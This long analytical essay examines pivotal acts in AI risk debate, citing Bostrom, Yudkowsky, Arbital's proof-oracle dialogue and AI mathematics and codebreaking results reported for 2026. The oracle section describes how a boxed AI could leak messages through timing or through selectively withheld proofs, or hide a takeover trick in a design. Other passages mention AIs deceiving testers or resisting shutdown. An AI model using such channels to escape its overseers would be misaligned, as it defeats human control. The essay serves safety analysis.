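A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as one depends on the situation, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely.

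Nuclear weapons make a decisive military advantage very hard to get. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a country this advantage only if it stopped nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. Pimpale lists several ways to do this, including destroying every missile and submarine at once, killing the leaders who would order the response, and building defences good enough to survive it. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such abilities speculative and says many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

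A pivotal capability can require much less than military dominance or lasting control. A group could upload fifty researchers, or develop a treatment to make people much smarter, without defeating anyone's army. The holder also doesn't have to stay in charge. Soares would like the first AGIs to do simple, limited jobs that end the acute risk period, and then to hand the future over to some more reliable process. An argument that nobody can overcome nuclear deterrence therefore counts only against plans that a nuclear power would fight to prevent.

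Anybody who could dominate the world could presumably stop other people from building AI, so a decisive strategic advantage will usually include a pivotal capability. Whether the holder would use it well is a separate question. Bostrom distinguishes having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale prefers to count willingness as part of the advantage, because a weapon that killed 99% of humanity might be an option for terrorists but would never be one for a democracy. That may be sensible for a study of likely attacks, but in a definition of a pivotal capability it would blur the difference between being able to do something and doing it.

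Pimpale defines a decisive advantage as the power and political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. This is almost the common meaning of "pivotal act". It would even cover the leaders of a joint international AI project if a treaty with strong punishments kept all other countries from competing.

*Superintelligence 8* lists Bostrom's six "cognitive superpowers", skills that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI's skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

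A superpower need not be pivotal. One commenter on the guide worried about an AI good enough at trading shares to acquire much of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader dominate them. If so, the AI's superpower would stop working as soon as it became important. A capability can also be pivotal without being a superpower. An AI only somewhat better than the best biologists at one problem might produce the treatment that makes people much smarter.

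The same chapter describes a threshold structured much like a pivotal capability. Bostrom asks which sets of abilities would let a "wise singleton", a patient and careful world authority with no opponents, eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks ordinary human intelligence is already enough. Superhuman ability looks necessary in plans about AI largely because other people would resist, or would keep building dangerous systems in the meantime.

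### Melting every GPU

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he uses "melt all GPUs" as a stand-in for a different act, which he didn't want to name. He believed that every act powerful enough to prevent an AI catastrophe lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable to discuss. He chose melting GPUs because it seemed about right both in the power it required and in how unacceptable it would be. He could then tell anyone who was outraged that he didn't plan to do it.

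In the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky says it would be easier to align an AI for the unnamed act than for melting GPUs. Machines that hunted down GPUs would have to work in the open air all over the world, and the AI would have to get an enormous number of details right. In the essay on MIRI's website, he calls melting GPUs "a mild overestimate" of the power and machine intelligence required. He adds that it has to be an overestimate, because otherwise melting GPUs would be the least demanding task that works and he would have to recommend it.

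Yudkowsky uses this example to test ideas about alignment by asking how someone would use an idea to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many proposals fail the test because the system they describe is too weak, or because it would not be easy to align if it were that strong. Objections to shutting down GPUs don't answer his question, just as complaints about blocked traffic don't help engineers who have parked heavy lorries on a new bridge to test its strength.

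Objections to a particular pivotal act don't show that a powerful AI is unnecessary. A critic might say, for example, that melting the world's GPUs would be an act of war and would cripple hospitals. These are excellent reasons not to do it, but they don't show that a less destructive act would take less power.

Defenders can make the same mistake by arguing that avoiding extinction is worth losing every GPU. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that anyone could build the machines, or that the benefit would last once factories made new chips. People who argue this are also defending a choice that Yudkowsky says would be needlessly difficult.

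Yudkowsky said that burning GPUs was only an example, but that the act he really had in mind was also outside the Overton window. So people who worry that a small group will use an AGI to do something drastic without asking anyone have not misunderstood him.

A critic of the estimate could describe a pivotal act that needs far less power, or argue that the estimate is too low because stopping AI for good would also mean controlling new factories and other kinds of processor. Yudkowsky doesn't name the act he is comparing it with, so anyone trying to use the test has to take his word that the overestimate is "mild".

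### Two identical strawberries

In the 2018 conversation published by MIRI, Yudkowsky proposed another task, in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate without destroying the world. The strawberries have to be identical down to the level of cells, though not of molecules. He thought the task contained 90% of the difficulty of alignment, "if not 99%".

He chose strawberries because nobody knows how to copy one so exactly. The AI would have to invent sophisticated biotechnology, but the task is clearly physically possible and raises no deep moral questions. It could still go wrong in many ways. The AI might build other superintelligences to help, prevent people from switching it off, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries to make it as certain as possible that they stay on the plate.

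Soares explains what each part of the task tests. Copying the cells requires a very capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its operators have managed to direct it. If it then does nothing more, it is either corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, or very well aligned with what people mean by doing nothing.

The strawberry task isn't a pivotal act, because making two strawberries wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Completing it wouldn't prove that the operators had a pivotal capability either, because they would still need a way to carry out a useful act. It would show that they could get a very powerful AI to do one job and then stop. The GPU example is mainly about how much power an act requires, whereas the strawberry task also tests whether anyone can control that power.

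Making identical strawberries is a good test even though nobody needs them. Having a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be more useful, but it would be a much easier test, because a person could steer the robot by remote control and taste the coffee to see if it had worked. A useless task also avoids arguments about whether the AI ought to do it.

An AI that could invent the biotechnology needed to copy a strawberry could probably also invent a plague. It is therefore a more dangerous mistake to assume that such an AI must be safe because it only copies fruit.

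A better criticism of the strawberry task as a measure is that it may require too much control. An AI that cared about people might keep acting after it finished the strawberries, in order to save lives. It would then fail the test but might still be safe enough for a pivotal act. Another is that the task may require less inventiveness than it seems to. A large team of biologists could perhaps grow matching strawberries through many decades of trial and error, so the test probably needs a deadline.

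## Proving theorems: a great capability with no known pivotal use

AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but nobody has yet described a convincing way to use this ability to prevent a catastrophe. Years earlier, writers on AI risk had asked what anyone would do with a superhuman mathematician, and their answers show how an ability can be impressive without being pivotal.

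### The proof oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob compares it with a genie, an AI that carries out orders in the world. A genie could use nanotechnology to protect people from other AIs, at least for a while, but it is much harder to see how answers alone would do that. Bob thinks the oracle would have to be much safer or easier to build to make up for this. An oracle that wrote the code for a genie would be just as useful as the genie, but no easier to make safe.

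Alice responds by adding restrictions. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans. Bob objects that the AI might learn a lot from its own code and manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives, so the AI can't hide a message in the delay. With so few bits, she would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. But a hostile AI could use even a one-bit answer to recommend the policy more likely to produce another hostile AI.

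In Alice's final design, nobody has to trust the AI's judgment. The operators choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, after which thermite destroys the checker.

This looks safe because the AI has almost no influence over what comes out. It can't get a false theorem past the checker, as long as the axioms are sound and the checker has no bugs. It also can't manipulate a reader or smuggle out code, because nobody sees the proof. It can still withhold a proof, which a comment on the page warns can cause trouble. If the operators asked a hundred questions and couldn't tell refusal from failure, the AI could in principle send a hundred-bit message by choosing which theorems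 to prove. Bob nevertheless agrees that the complete system might work.

Bob then calls the oracle useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She says the oracle could take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years, but Bob sees that as only one more contribution to a large pool. He estimates that if MIRI had always had the oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by a week or a month. Its researchers spend most of their time working out what to prove, and by the time they know exactly which theorem they need, they almost always know whether it is true.

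Bob's estimate applies to one institute's research, and other people might get more out of the oracle. Engineers who wanted to show that a program has no security holes of a certain kind would know what to prove. But nobody knows how to write "this AI will not kill people" as a theorem, so nobody can ask the oracle to prove it.

Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems itself, perhaps with the outline of an AI design. This would help with the slowest part of MIRI's work, but it would bring back the danger, because the AI could hide a trick in the outline that later allowed it to take over. Bob says researchers have already found several tricks that might do this.

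The oracle would have some uses. Another comment describes it as equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Machines can check proofs, so a programmer can turn the question "does this theorem have a proof shorter than a million symbols?" into such a formula. Even if the oracle answers only yes or no, its operators can recover a whole solution by asking about one digit at a time.

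A powerful enough oracle could break codes in this way. RSA, a common encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers when only their product is public. For each binary digit of the smaller prime, the operators could ask for a proof that the digit is 1. The primes behind a 2,048-bit key have about 1,024 binary digits each, so the operators could write down all the questions in advance. They would get the key without seeing any of the proofs.

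Codebreaking is a considerable power, but someone would still have to explain how it prevents a catastrophe. According to Arbital, if a reader thinks of a clever use for the oracle that puts the world on a direct path to a good outcome, MIRI would make it a high research priority.

### A pivotal act made of proofs

In their September 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a version of this question that didn't involve thermite. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if such an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans, building it would become "the obvious line of research to pursue". He added that he wouldn't know how to build it safely and that humanity would still be in danger.

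Yudkowsky gave an example in which aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. People could try to build a shallow mind that practised on its own and memorised an enormous number of patterns in proofs, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. It would also need a procedure to direct its search, because proving a theorem usually means choosing smaller theorems to prove first. Yudkowsky thought this procedure might be powerful enough even if the system couldn't reflect on itself. He wasn't sure any of this would work, but his model didn't rule it out.

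The aliens alone save the world in this example. Yudkowsky needed them because he knew of no real situation in which a proof would save it.

Ngo had chosen theorem proving as a clear example of solving intellectual problems, but he was more interested in scientific problems, in which he included alignment. Yudkowsky thought science was much more dangerous to automate. A machine can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientific AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world and often plan experiments, which means working out what effects its actions will have. He also suspected that skill at one hard task tends to bring skill at others.

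They also considered an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be meaningfully less dangerous than an AI doing active science, but he couldn't see how to use it for a pivotal act. He offered to build a very safe rock for anyone who could save the world with one, to make the point that safety alone isn't enough.

### From proofs to a ban

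*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022), a post by azsantosk, proposes a pivotal act for this kind of AI. The AI in this plan can do more than Arbital's oracle, since it answers questions and is strong at computer science when the task can be stated formally. Its owners would use it to make at least $100 billion and spend the money on an international organisation that looks for dangerous AGI research. They would then persuade the researchers to stop and governments to support a ban.

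To raise the money, azsantosk suggests using the AI in finance, nuclear energy, materials science and several other fields, and thinks few people have looked for such uses because the AI didn't exist yet. But how much money a proof can make depends on how well the model it is about matches reality. An AI might prove that a trading strategy is the best one possible in some model of the stock market, but it can't prove that the real market behaves like the model. Mathematics prizes wouldn't raise enough either. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the plan would need 100,000 such prizes.

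Arbital lists making a billion dollars on the stock market among the events that don't change the game. Even if the AI did earn azsantosk's sum, which is a hundred times larger, its owners would still have to find something decisive to buy with it.

The plan would fund surveillance. According to azsantosk, the NSA and CIA have annual budgets of $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. A new agency might achieve more for its money because it would have no entrenched bureaucracy, political interference or lobbying by contractors. This is optimistic, since contractors would soon lobby an agency with $100 billion to spend. The AI would help by attacking common forms of encryption and finding zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers.

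Finding a dangerous project doesn't stop it, so the plan also needs a ban, and azsantosk admits having thought much less about this part. The organisation would try to become the recognised international authority on the problem. It would use diplomacy to dissuade the few state projects and seek an agreement to limit computing power, so that brilliant individuals couldn't eventually build an AGI at home. None of these steps requires proving a theorem, and the surveillance might even make them harder, because the organisation would need moral authority, which governments might not grant to a private group that had been reading their messages.

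One commenter objected that these were two separate plans, one for getting rich and one for preventing a catastrophe once somebody is rich. The commenter argued that many clever people already look for ways to get rich with AI, and that the money, if it ever came, would more likely come from a very rich person or a government. azsantosk conceded that a rich backer might be the most likely route and could start immediately, without waiting for any AI.

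If a billionaire could pay for the organisation today, the plan has little need for an AI that can prove theorems. azsantosk still thought the AI might provide more than money, and gave zero-days as an example. The best remaining case for a pivotal use of mathematics in this plan is therefore that it would help the organisation break into other people's systems.

Another commenter warned that somebody would try to steal an AI that earned $100 billion. azsantosk answered that its owners would keep it shielded and offline, so only a state would be likely to succeed. But states are the ones who would want to steal a codebreaking machine, though they might not need to if they could build their own.

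### The Riemann hypothesis falls

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely related to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that certain points where the function equals zero all lie on one line. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate much more precisely how many primes are below a given number. Alice suggested it as something worth asking the oracle, and Arbital listed proving it alongside making a billion dollars.

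On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work, in which Alpöge chose the directions to explore while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Specialists confirmed the next day that the files compiled, that the theorem matched the original hypothesis, and that the proof used no unproven assumptions. Several independent checking programs also accepted the proof. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

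Few people had expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, who have strong track records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that AI would solve any further Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The article also mentions a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing material to help it think.

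The proof followed several other results that, not long ago, would each have been the biggest of the year in mathematics. In September, an internal OpenAI model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls this only the second solution to a Millennium problem. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP is different from VNP, a statement about how hard it is to compute with polynomials that researchers regard as a step towards the P versus NP problem.

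The result closest to Arbital's oracle is OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the subject of Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a restricted form of the problem that SAT solvers work on. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2^*n* attempts, and many computer scientists believed that every method must take a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. The refutation shows that some method does better, but that method may still be slow. A method that took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would also have refuted the hypothesis, but with a thousand variables it would still need about 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could manage.

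None of these theorems ended the acute risk period or gave anybody a direct way to end it. Groups that could build dangerous AI before the Riemann proof could still build it afterwards. Arbital's classification has therefore held up in its most severe test, now that an AI has actually solved the problem Alice thought of.

Yudkowsky's reaction may seem to contradict this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him saying that, of all mathematical results, people had most often named this one in advance as the early warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce uranium that is.

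An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be very strong evidence that AI is becoming dangerous without itself making anyone safer or less safe, just as a canary's death warns miners about the air without poisoning them. Arbital's list concerns the theorem's effect on the world, while Yudkowsky was worried about what else the prover can do.

### What AI can do to codes

Codebreaking was the part of azsantosk's plan that mathematics could help most, and AI has made progress on it. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number from an old public challenge. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the work took about 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost around $414,000. AI agents helped write and tune the code, which cut the cost of the most expensive stage by a factor of about ten.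 Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Lu's agents improved the engineering of a known method, the general number field sieve, whose difficulty rises steeply with the size of the number. The standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number *N* is roughly

e^(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

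By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 80 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, and would cost about $30 million at Lu's prices. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about 90 billion times as much, which would cost hundreds of times what the whole world produces in a year. The formula is crude and ignores practical problems such as memory, but no likely correction would make the longer key affordable to break, so an organisation that wanted to read modern messages would need a new method.

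Google DeepMind's agents did find a new attack on older keys. The Russian article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes this attack on RSA digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its sender. RSA signatures add fixed data to a message to prevent forgery. The agents showed that this protection fails if an attacker controls about half of the data to be signed. Their attack on 1,024-bit keys is 1,600 times better than the best earlier one and needs less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. Standards bodies have already retired keys of that length, and the attack doesn't threaten 2,048-bit keys.

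The newer codes have held up as well. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions that underlie two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a quantum attack that beats earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that at real key sizes it is "still dramatically slower" than existing methods. The attack lowered the company's long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure, but the other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without it. Better mathematics can therefore help people make codes as well as break them.

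Public results may understate what an organisation with a secret method could do. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI laboratories hold unpublished results that would break some encryption in use. He didn't know what they were, and he later added that the results he was nearly sure of fell far short of a fast way to factor large numbers. Two days after his first post, he wrote that the laboratories would soon publish a theoretical advance that posed no immediate danger to deployed systems. The lattice papers fit that description, so some of the results may already be public.

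Secrecy would matter a great deal to azsantosk's organisation, because its targets could change their codes once they learned of the attack, though changing them can take a long time. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, American agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace the methods their most important systems use to establish keys, until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures in those systems, and until 2035 to replace most of the rest. A group with a secret method might have years to read other people's messages and could learn a lot about who was building what, but it would still have to stop the dangerous projects it found.

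### Mathematics before science

In a later conversation in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which abilities AI would gain first. Ngo predicted that mathematics would be like the board game Go, which AI had mastered with less deep thinking than many people had expected. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and pointed out that "Go has fallen and Math has not". He said he would be very surprised if AI found it harder to keep up with the most advanced human mathematics than to develop its own nanotechnology.

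They were right about the order. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that theoretical computer science, which is also purely deductive, was the next field to see a run of major AI results. Physics has been slower because it ultimately depends on experiments. One OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) trying to find a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed.

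This doesn't show that mathematics is shallow. An AI that practises proofs can find out almost at once whether each attempt succeeded, whereas an AI that designs molecular machines must wait for somebody to build them. With such quick and reliable feedback, AI would get good at mathematics first even if it required very deep thought. The Riemann proof also shows signs of depth. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker result used many familiar ideas, but that the new one looks completely different at first glance.

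The systems that did this work are also very unlike the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2021, which would do nothing but proofs and might stay safe because it was so narrow. The Riemann proof came out of a long collaboration with Claude, a general model that also writes software and talks to people about any subject. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a staff member simply told a research version of the model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line.

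Nobody used Claude as Alice would have wanted, either. It suggested ideas to Alpöge throughout, and mathematicians are now studying its proof to learn from it. Bob thought such a rich channel of communication too dangerous to allow. The results of 2026 are therefore little evidence about whether an AI that only proves theorems would be safe. They also can't rule out a pivotal use for the models behind them, because a model that can prove theorems may also be able to do something more important.

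People disagree about how much else an AI that can prove hard theorems could do. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, argues in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* that the hardest problems in nearly every other field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks AI now lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to outperform the best humans everywhere. *Understanding AI* allows for the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

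Wang's argument treats intellectual difficulty as a single scale, and what he calls plumbing and experimentation may be most of the work. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought similar things set science apart from proving theorems. His claim in 2026 was more limited than Wang's. He expected the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Developers can test whether a new training method produces a more capable model, but they have no comparable test of whether a model will remain safe once it is powerful enough to do great harm. If Yudkowsky is right, the same methods could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI much more than they help anyone control it.

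## Whether an AI can be strong enough to matter and too weak to be dangerous

An AI that only proves theorems might be safe, but nobody knows how to use it to prevent a catastrophe. An AI that could build molecular machines might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also cause one. A pivotal weak act would avoid this problem. It is a pivotal act that a passively safe AI could carry out, where "passively safe" means too weak to do great harm, whatever the AI's goals. Yudkowsky argues in the essay on MIRI's website that there are no pivotal weak acts.

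He spreads the argument over six of the essay's 43 points. Put together, they come to roughly this:

1. Stopping everyone else from building a lethal AGI takes a great deal of power.
2. People can't do it with the abilities they have now, because the groups they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. They need an AI that can do things they couldn't have worked out for themselves.
3. An AI with that much ability is not passively safe.
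4. Nobody can give an AI the useful ability without the dangerous ones, because the methods that solve useful problems also solve dangerous problems.
5. Nobody can get round this by drilling a limited AI on the task until it succeeds. The task is too expensive to rehearse millions of times, and other people would notice the failures.
6. Therefore no AI is both strong enough for a pivotal act and safe because of its weakness.

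The claims that skills spread easily and that practice won't get an AI far enough together form a dilemma, though they may seem inconsistent. An AI can't do a job that nobody can rehearse unless its skills spread beyond what it has practised, and if they do, they will spread to dangerous jobs as well.

Researchers who know the argument well disagree about much of it. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight team members on each point of the essay. They largely agreed that skills spread beyond the tasks developers want, but were divided over whether weak AI could be enough and whether a pivotal act requires a dangerous system. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among those they disagreed with most, mainly because they took such an act to mean a sudden move by a few people.

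### Power that people already have

Stopping the many companies and governments that might one day build a lethal AGI, some of them in secret, would take great power, but the AI doesn't have to supply all of it. Governments already have armies, courts and export controls. If they were willing to use them, the AI would only have to provide whatever was missing, such as a convincing demonstration of the danger or a way to check that nobody was cheating. One of the eight DeepMind researchers thought people could end the acute risk period by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI, without any AI having dangerous abilities.

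*Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review of Yudkowsky's essay, makes a similar objection. It argues that pausing AI progress requires different skills from burning every GPU, and that the essay leads readers to overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help at all.

Yudkowsky had considered help of this kind and dismissed it. His example is an AI that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He is surely right about arguments on Twitter, but less obviously right about a demonstration that frightened several major governments into acting, although nobody can say in advance what would frighten them enough.

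The claim that people need an AI to do things beyond them also leaves out jobs that are easy to understand but too big for the people available. The review describes AI agents that look for security flaws overnight, reading all of a program's source code and testing dozens of unusual cases. The agents do almost nothing that its author couldn't follow. They are useful because they are fast, don't get tired, and anyone can run more of them.

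Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking the world's data centres for forbidden AI projects takes 20 million hours of expert reading a year. That is full-time work for 10,000 experts, and there may not be that many. Many copies of a fairly ordinary AI could do the reading, so the plan would have to wait for AI, but not for a brilliant one. The owners of the data centres would also have to let the inspectors in, and faster reading doesn't solve that problem.

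In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky considered whether a system could do good research by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule this out, but he thought it would be very surprising.

### Unknown or impossible

The essay makes two different claims about pivotal weak acts. In one place, Yudkowsky says that nobody has named one because "nothing like that exists". In another, he says only that none are known, "and not for want of people looking". The first claim is stronger because it rules out every act anyone could think of, while the second is only about what people have found so far, and anyone could refute it by naming an act.

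An unsuccessful search is some evidence that there is nothing to find. If *p* is the chance, before the search, that a pivotal weak act exists, and *q* is the chance that the search would have found it, then the chance that it exists after the search has failed is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Someone who starts at 50% and thinks the search had a 95% chance of success should end up at about 5%. If they think the search had only a 50% chance, they should end up at 33%, which is far from a proof of impossibility.

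This search may not have been very thorough. Few people have taken part, and for most of that time they had to guess what AI would be able to do. Anyone who found an act might have kept quiet about it, as Yudkowsky does about the act he has in mind. But the steps of his argument are meant to show that there was never much chance of finding one. If they are sound, *p* was low from the start and the search hardly matters.

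A company that plans to save the world with a weak AI has to know how, so it is in trouble if nobody has thought of a suitable act, even if one exists. But someone who says that looking for a pivotal weak act is a waste of time, or that humanity has no choice but to build a dangerous AI, needs to claim that no such act exists.

### Too weak to do harm

Yudkowsky compares an AGI performing a pivotal task to the core of a nuclear reactor. A reactor isn't passively safe in the way a sponge is, because it stays safe only as long as its design keeps the reaction under control.

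His essay also lists several kinds of system that would kill everyone if unaligned. One is smart enough to design molecular machines and has permission to build them. Another has no permission but can get onto the internet and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. A third can hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. A fourth is any AI that can manipulate people as if they were machinery and has some way to communicate with them. So an AI may be lethal even without a body, money or authority.

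In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that an AI capable of original science will be hard to keep from being strategic about the outside world, because such science requires it to be strategic about its own thoughts. It must pick out the few questions worth thinking about from a vast number of useless ones. The conclusion doesn't follow automatically, since a chess program is highly selective about which moves it considers but doesn't pursue goals outside the game.

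The chess program is safe partly because it knows only about chess, and an AI that invents new technology could hardly be so ignorant. Yudkowsky asked of an AI able to invent nanotechnology, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" Ngo found Yudkowsky's position more compelling when he went through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology, though he wasn't sure how much of this came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

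The best current models are no longer passively safe in at least one field, cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. When told to attack and given access to a vulnerable network, the model carried out multi-stage attacks and found and exploited flaws by itself, work that would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

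Even so, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. An AI that is not passively safe can still pose little risk, because passive safety depends only on what the AI could do with the worst possible goals, while the risk also depends on how it behaves and on the precautions around it.

Anthropic now sells one model in two forms that differ mainly in those precautions. According to TechSpot, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available to approved organisations. The public version therefore has the dangerous skills too, and customers rely on the safeguards to keep anyone from using them.

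These models don't fit neatly into Yudkowsky's argument. They aren't passively safe, but nobody has shown that they could kill everyone. Cars and chemical plants are in the same position, and people have learned to live with them. Even if a pivotal act needs an AI that isn't passively safe, an AI in this middle range might be able to perform one. Its owners would have to take precautions, but a mistake wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

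Yudkowsky replies that every way he knows to stop other AGI projects takes something like nanotechnology, so the AI would have to be capable enough to be lethal. He also doesn't expect a long period in which AI is strong enough to matter but too weak to be dangerous. In his first conversation with Ngo, in 2021, he guessed that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody scaled it up.

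The end of the range may also be hard to predict. A commenter under the 2026 review suggested that danger might stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even if AI improves at a steady rate. An AI that starts 50 points below the threshold and gains one point a month would look harmless for more than four years. The model that crossed the threshold might be only slightly better than the one before it, but good enough to deceive the people testing it.

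### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky uses driving to explain why abilities come in bundles. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones. The system may never have driven a blue car or needed to, but it could drive one if something ever pointed it towards one. Its designers can hope to make it refuse, which would be an achievement in alignment, but they can't remove the ability.

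As evidence, he points out that people design cars although the human brain has no special region for car design. He also mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a complex enough system could learn general skills, while Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and to generalise more than Yudkowsky had expected.

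Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence that an AI can reason without pursuing goals. It could do many reasoning tasks without being very agentic, meaning that it didn't do much planning or acting to bring about results in the world. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 mostly combined an enormous number of shallow patterns it had memorised, so it wasn't much evidence about minds that think deeply.

Yudkowsky also thought that people who don't know how different skills work underestimate what those skills have in common. Someone who sees only the face of a watch might think the hour and minute hands move for unrelated reasons, but opening it would show that they share a battery. Ngo suggested that ignorance can also make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind able to see could also hear. So not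 knowing how intelligence works doesn't support either side's view.

The comparison is weak because red and blue cars differ only in their paint, so anyone who can drive one can drive the other. People disagree about whether inventing a medicine and seizing power are that similar, or more like driving a car and flying a helicopter.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its strong hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, this supports the claim that a useful ability brings dangerous ones with it.

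Not everyone believes this account. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that the improvement probably came mainly from training aimed at these skills, rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger model, though this is an outsider's guess. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That might be because any strong general model learns to hack, or because both companies trained their models to do it.

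Even on Anthropic's account, the example shows skill at programming carrying over only to hacking, which is closely related. People who fix flaws in software have to find them first, and finding them is most of what a hacker does. It would be much more worrying if an AI trained only to program turned out to be good at manipulating politicians.

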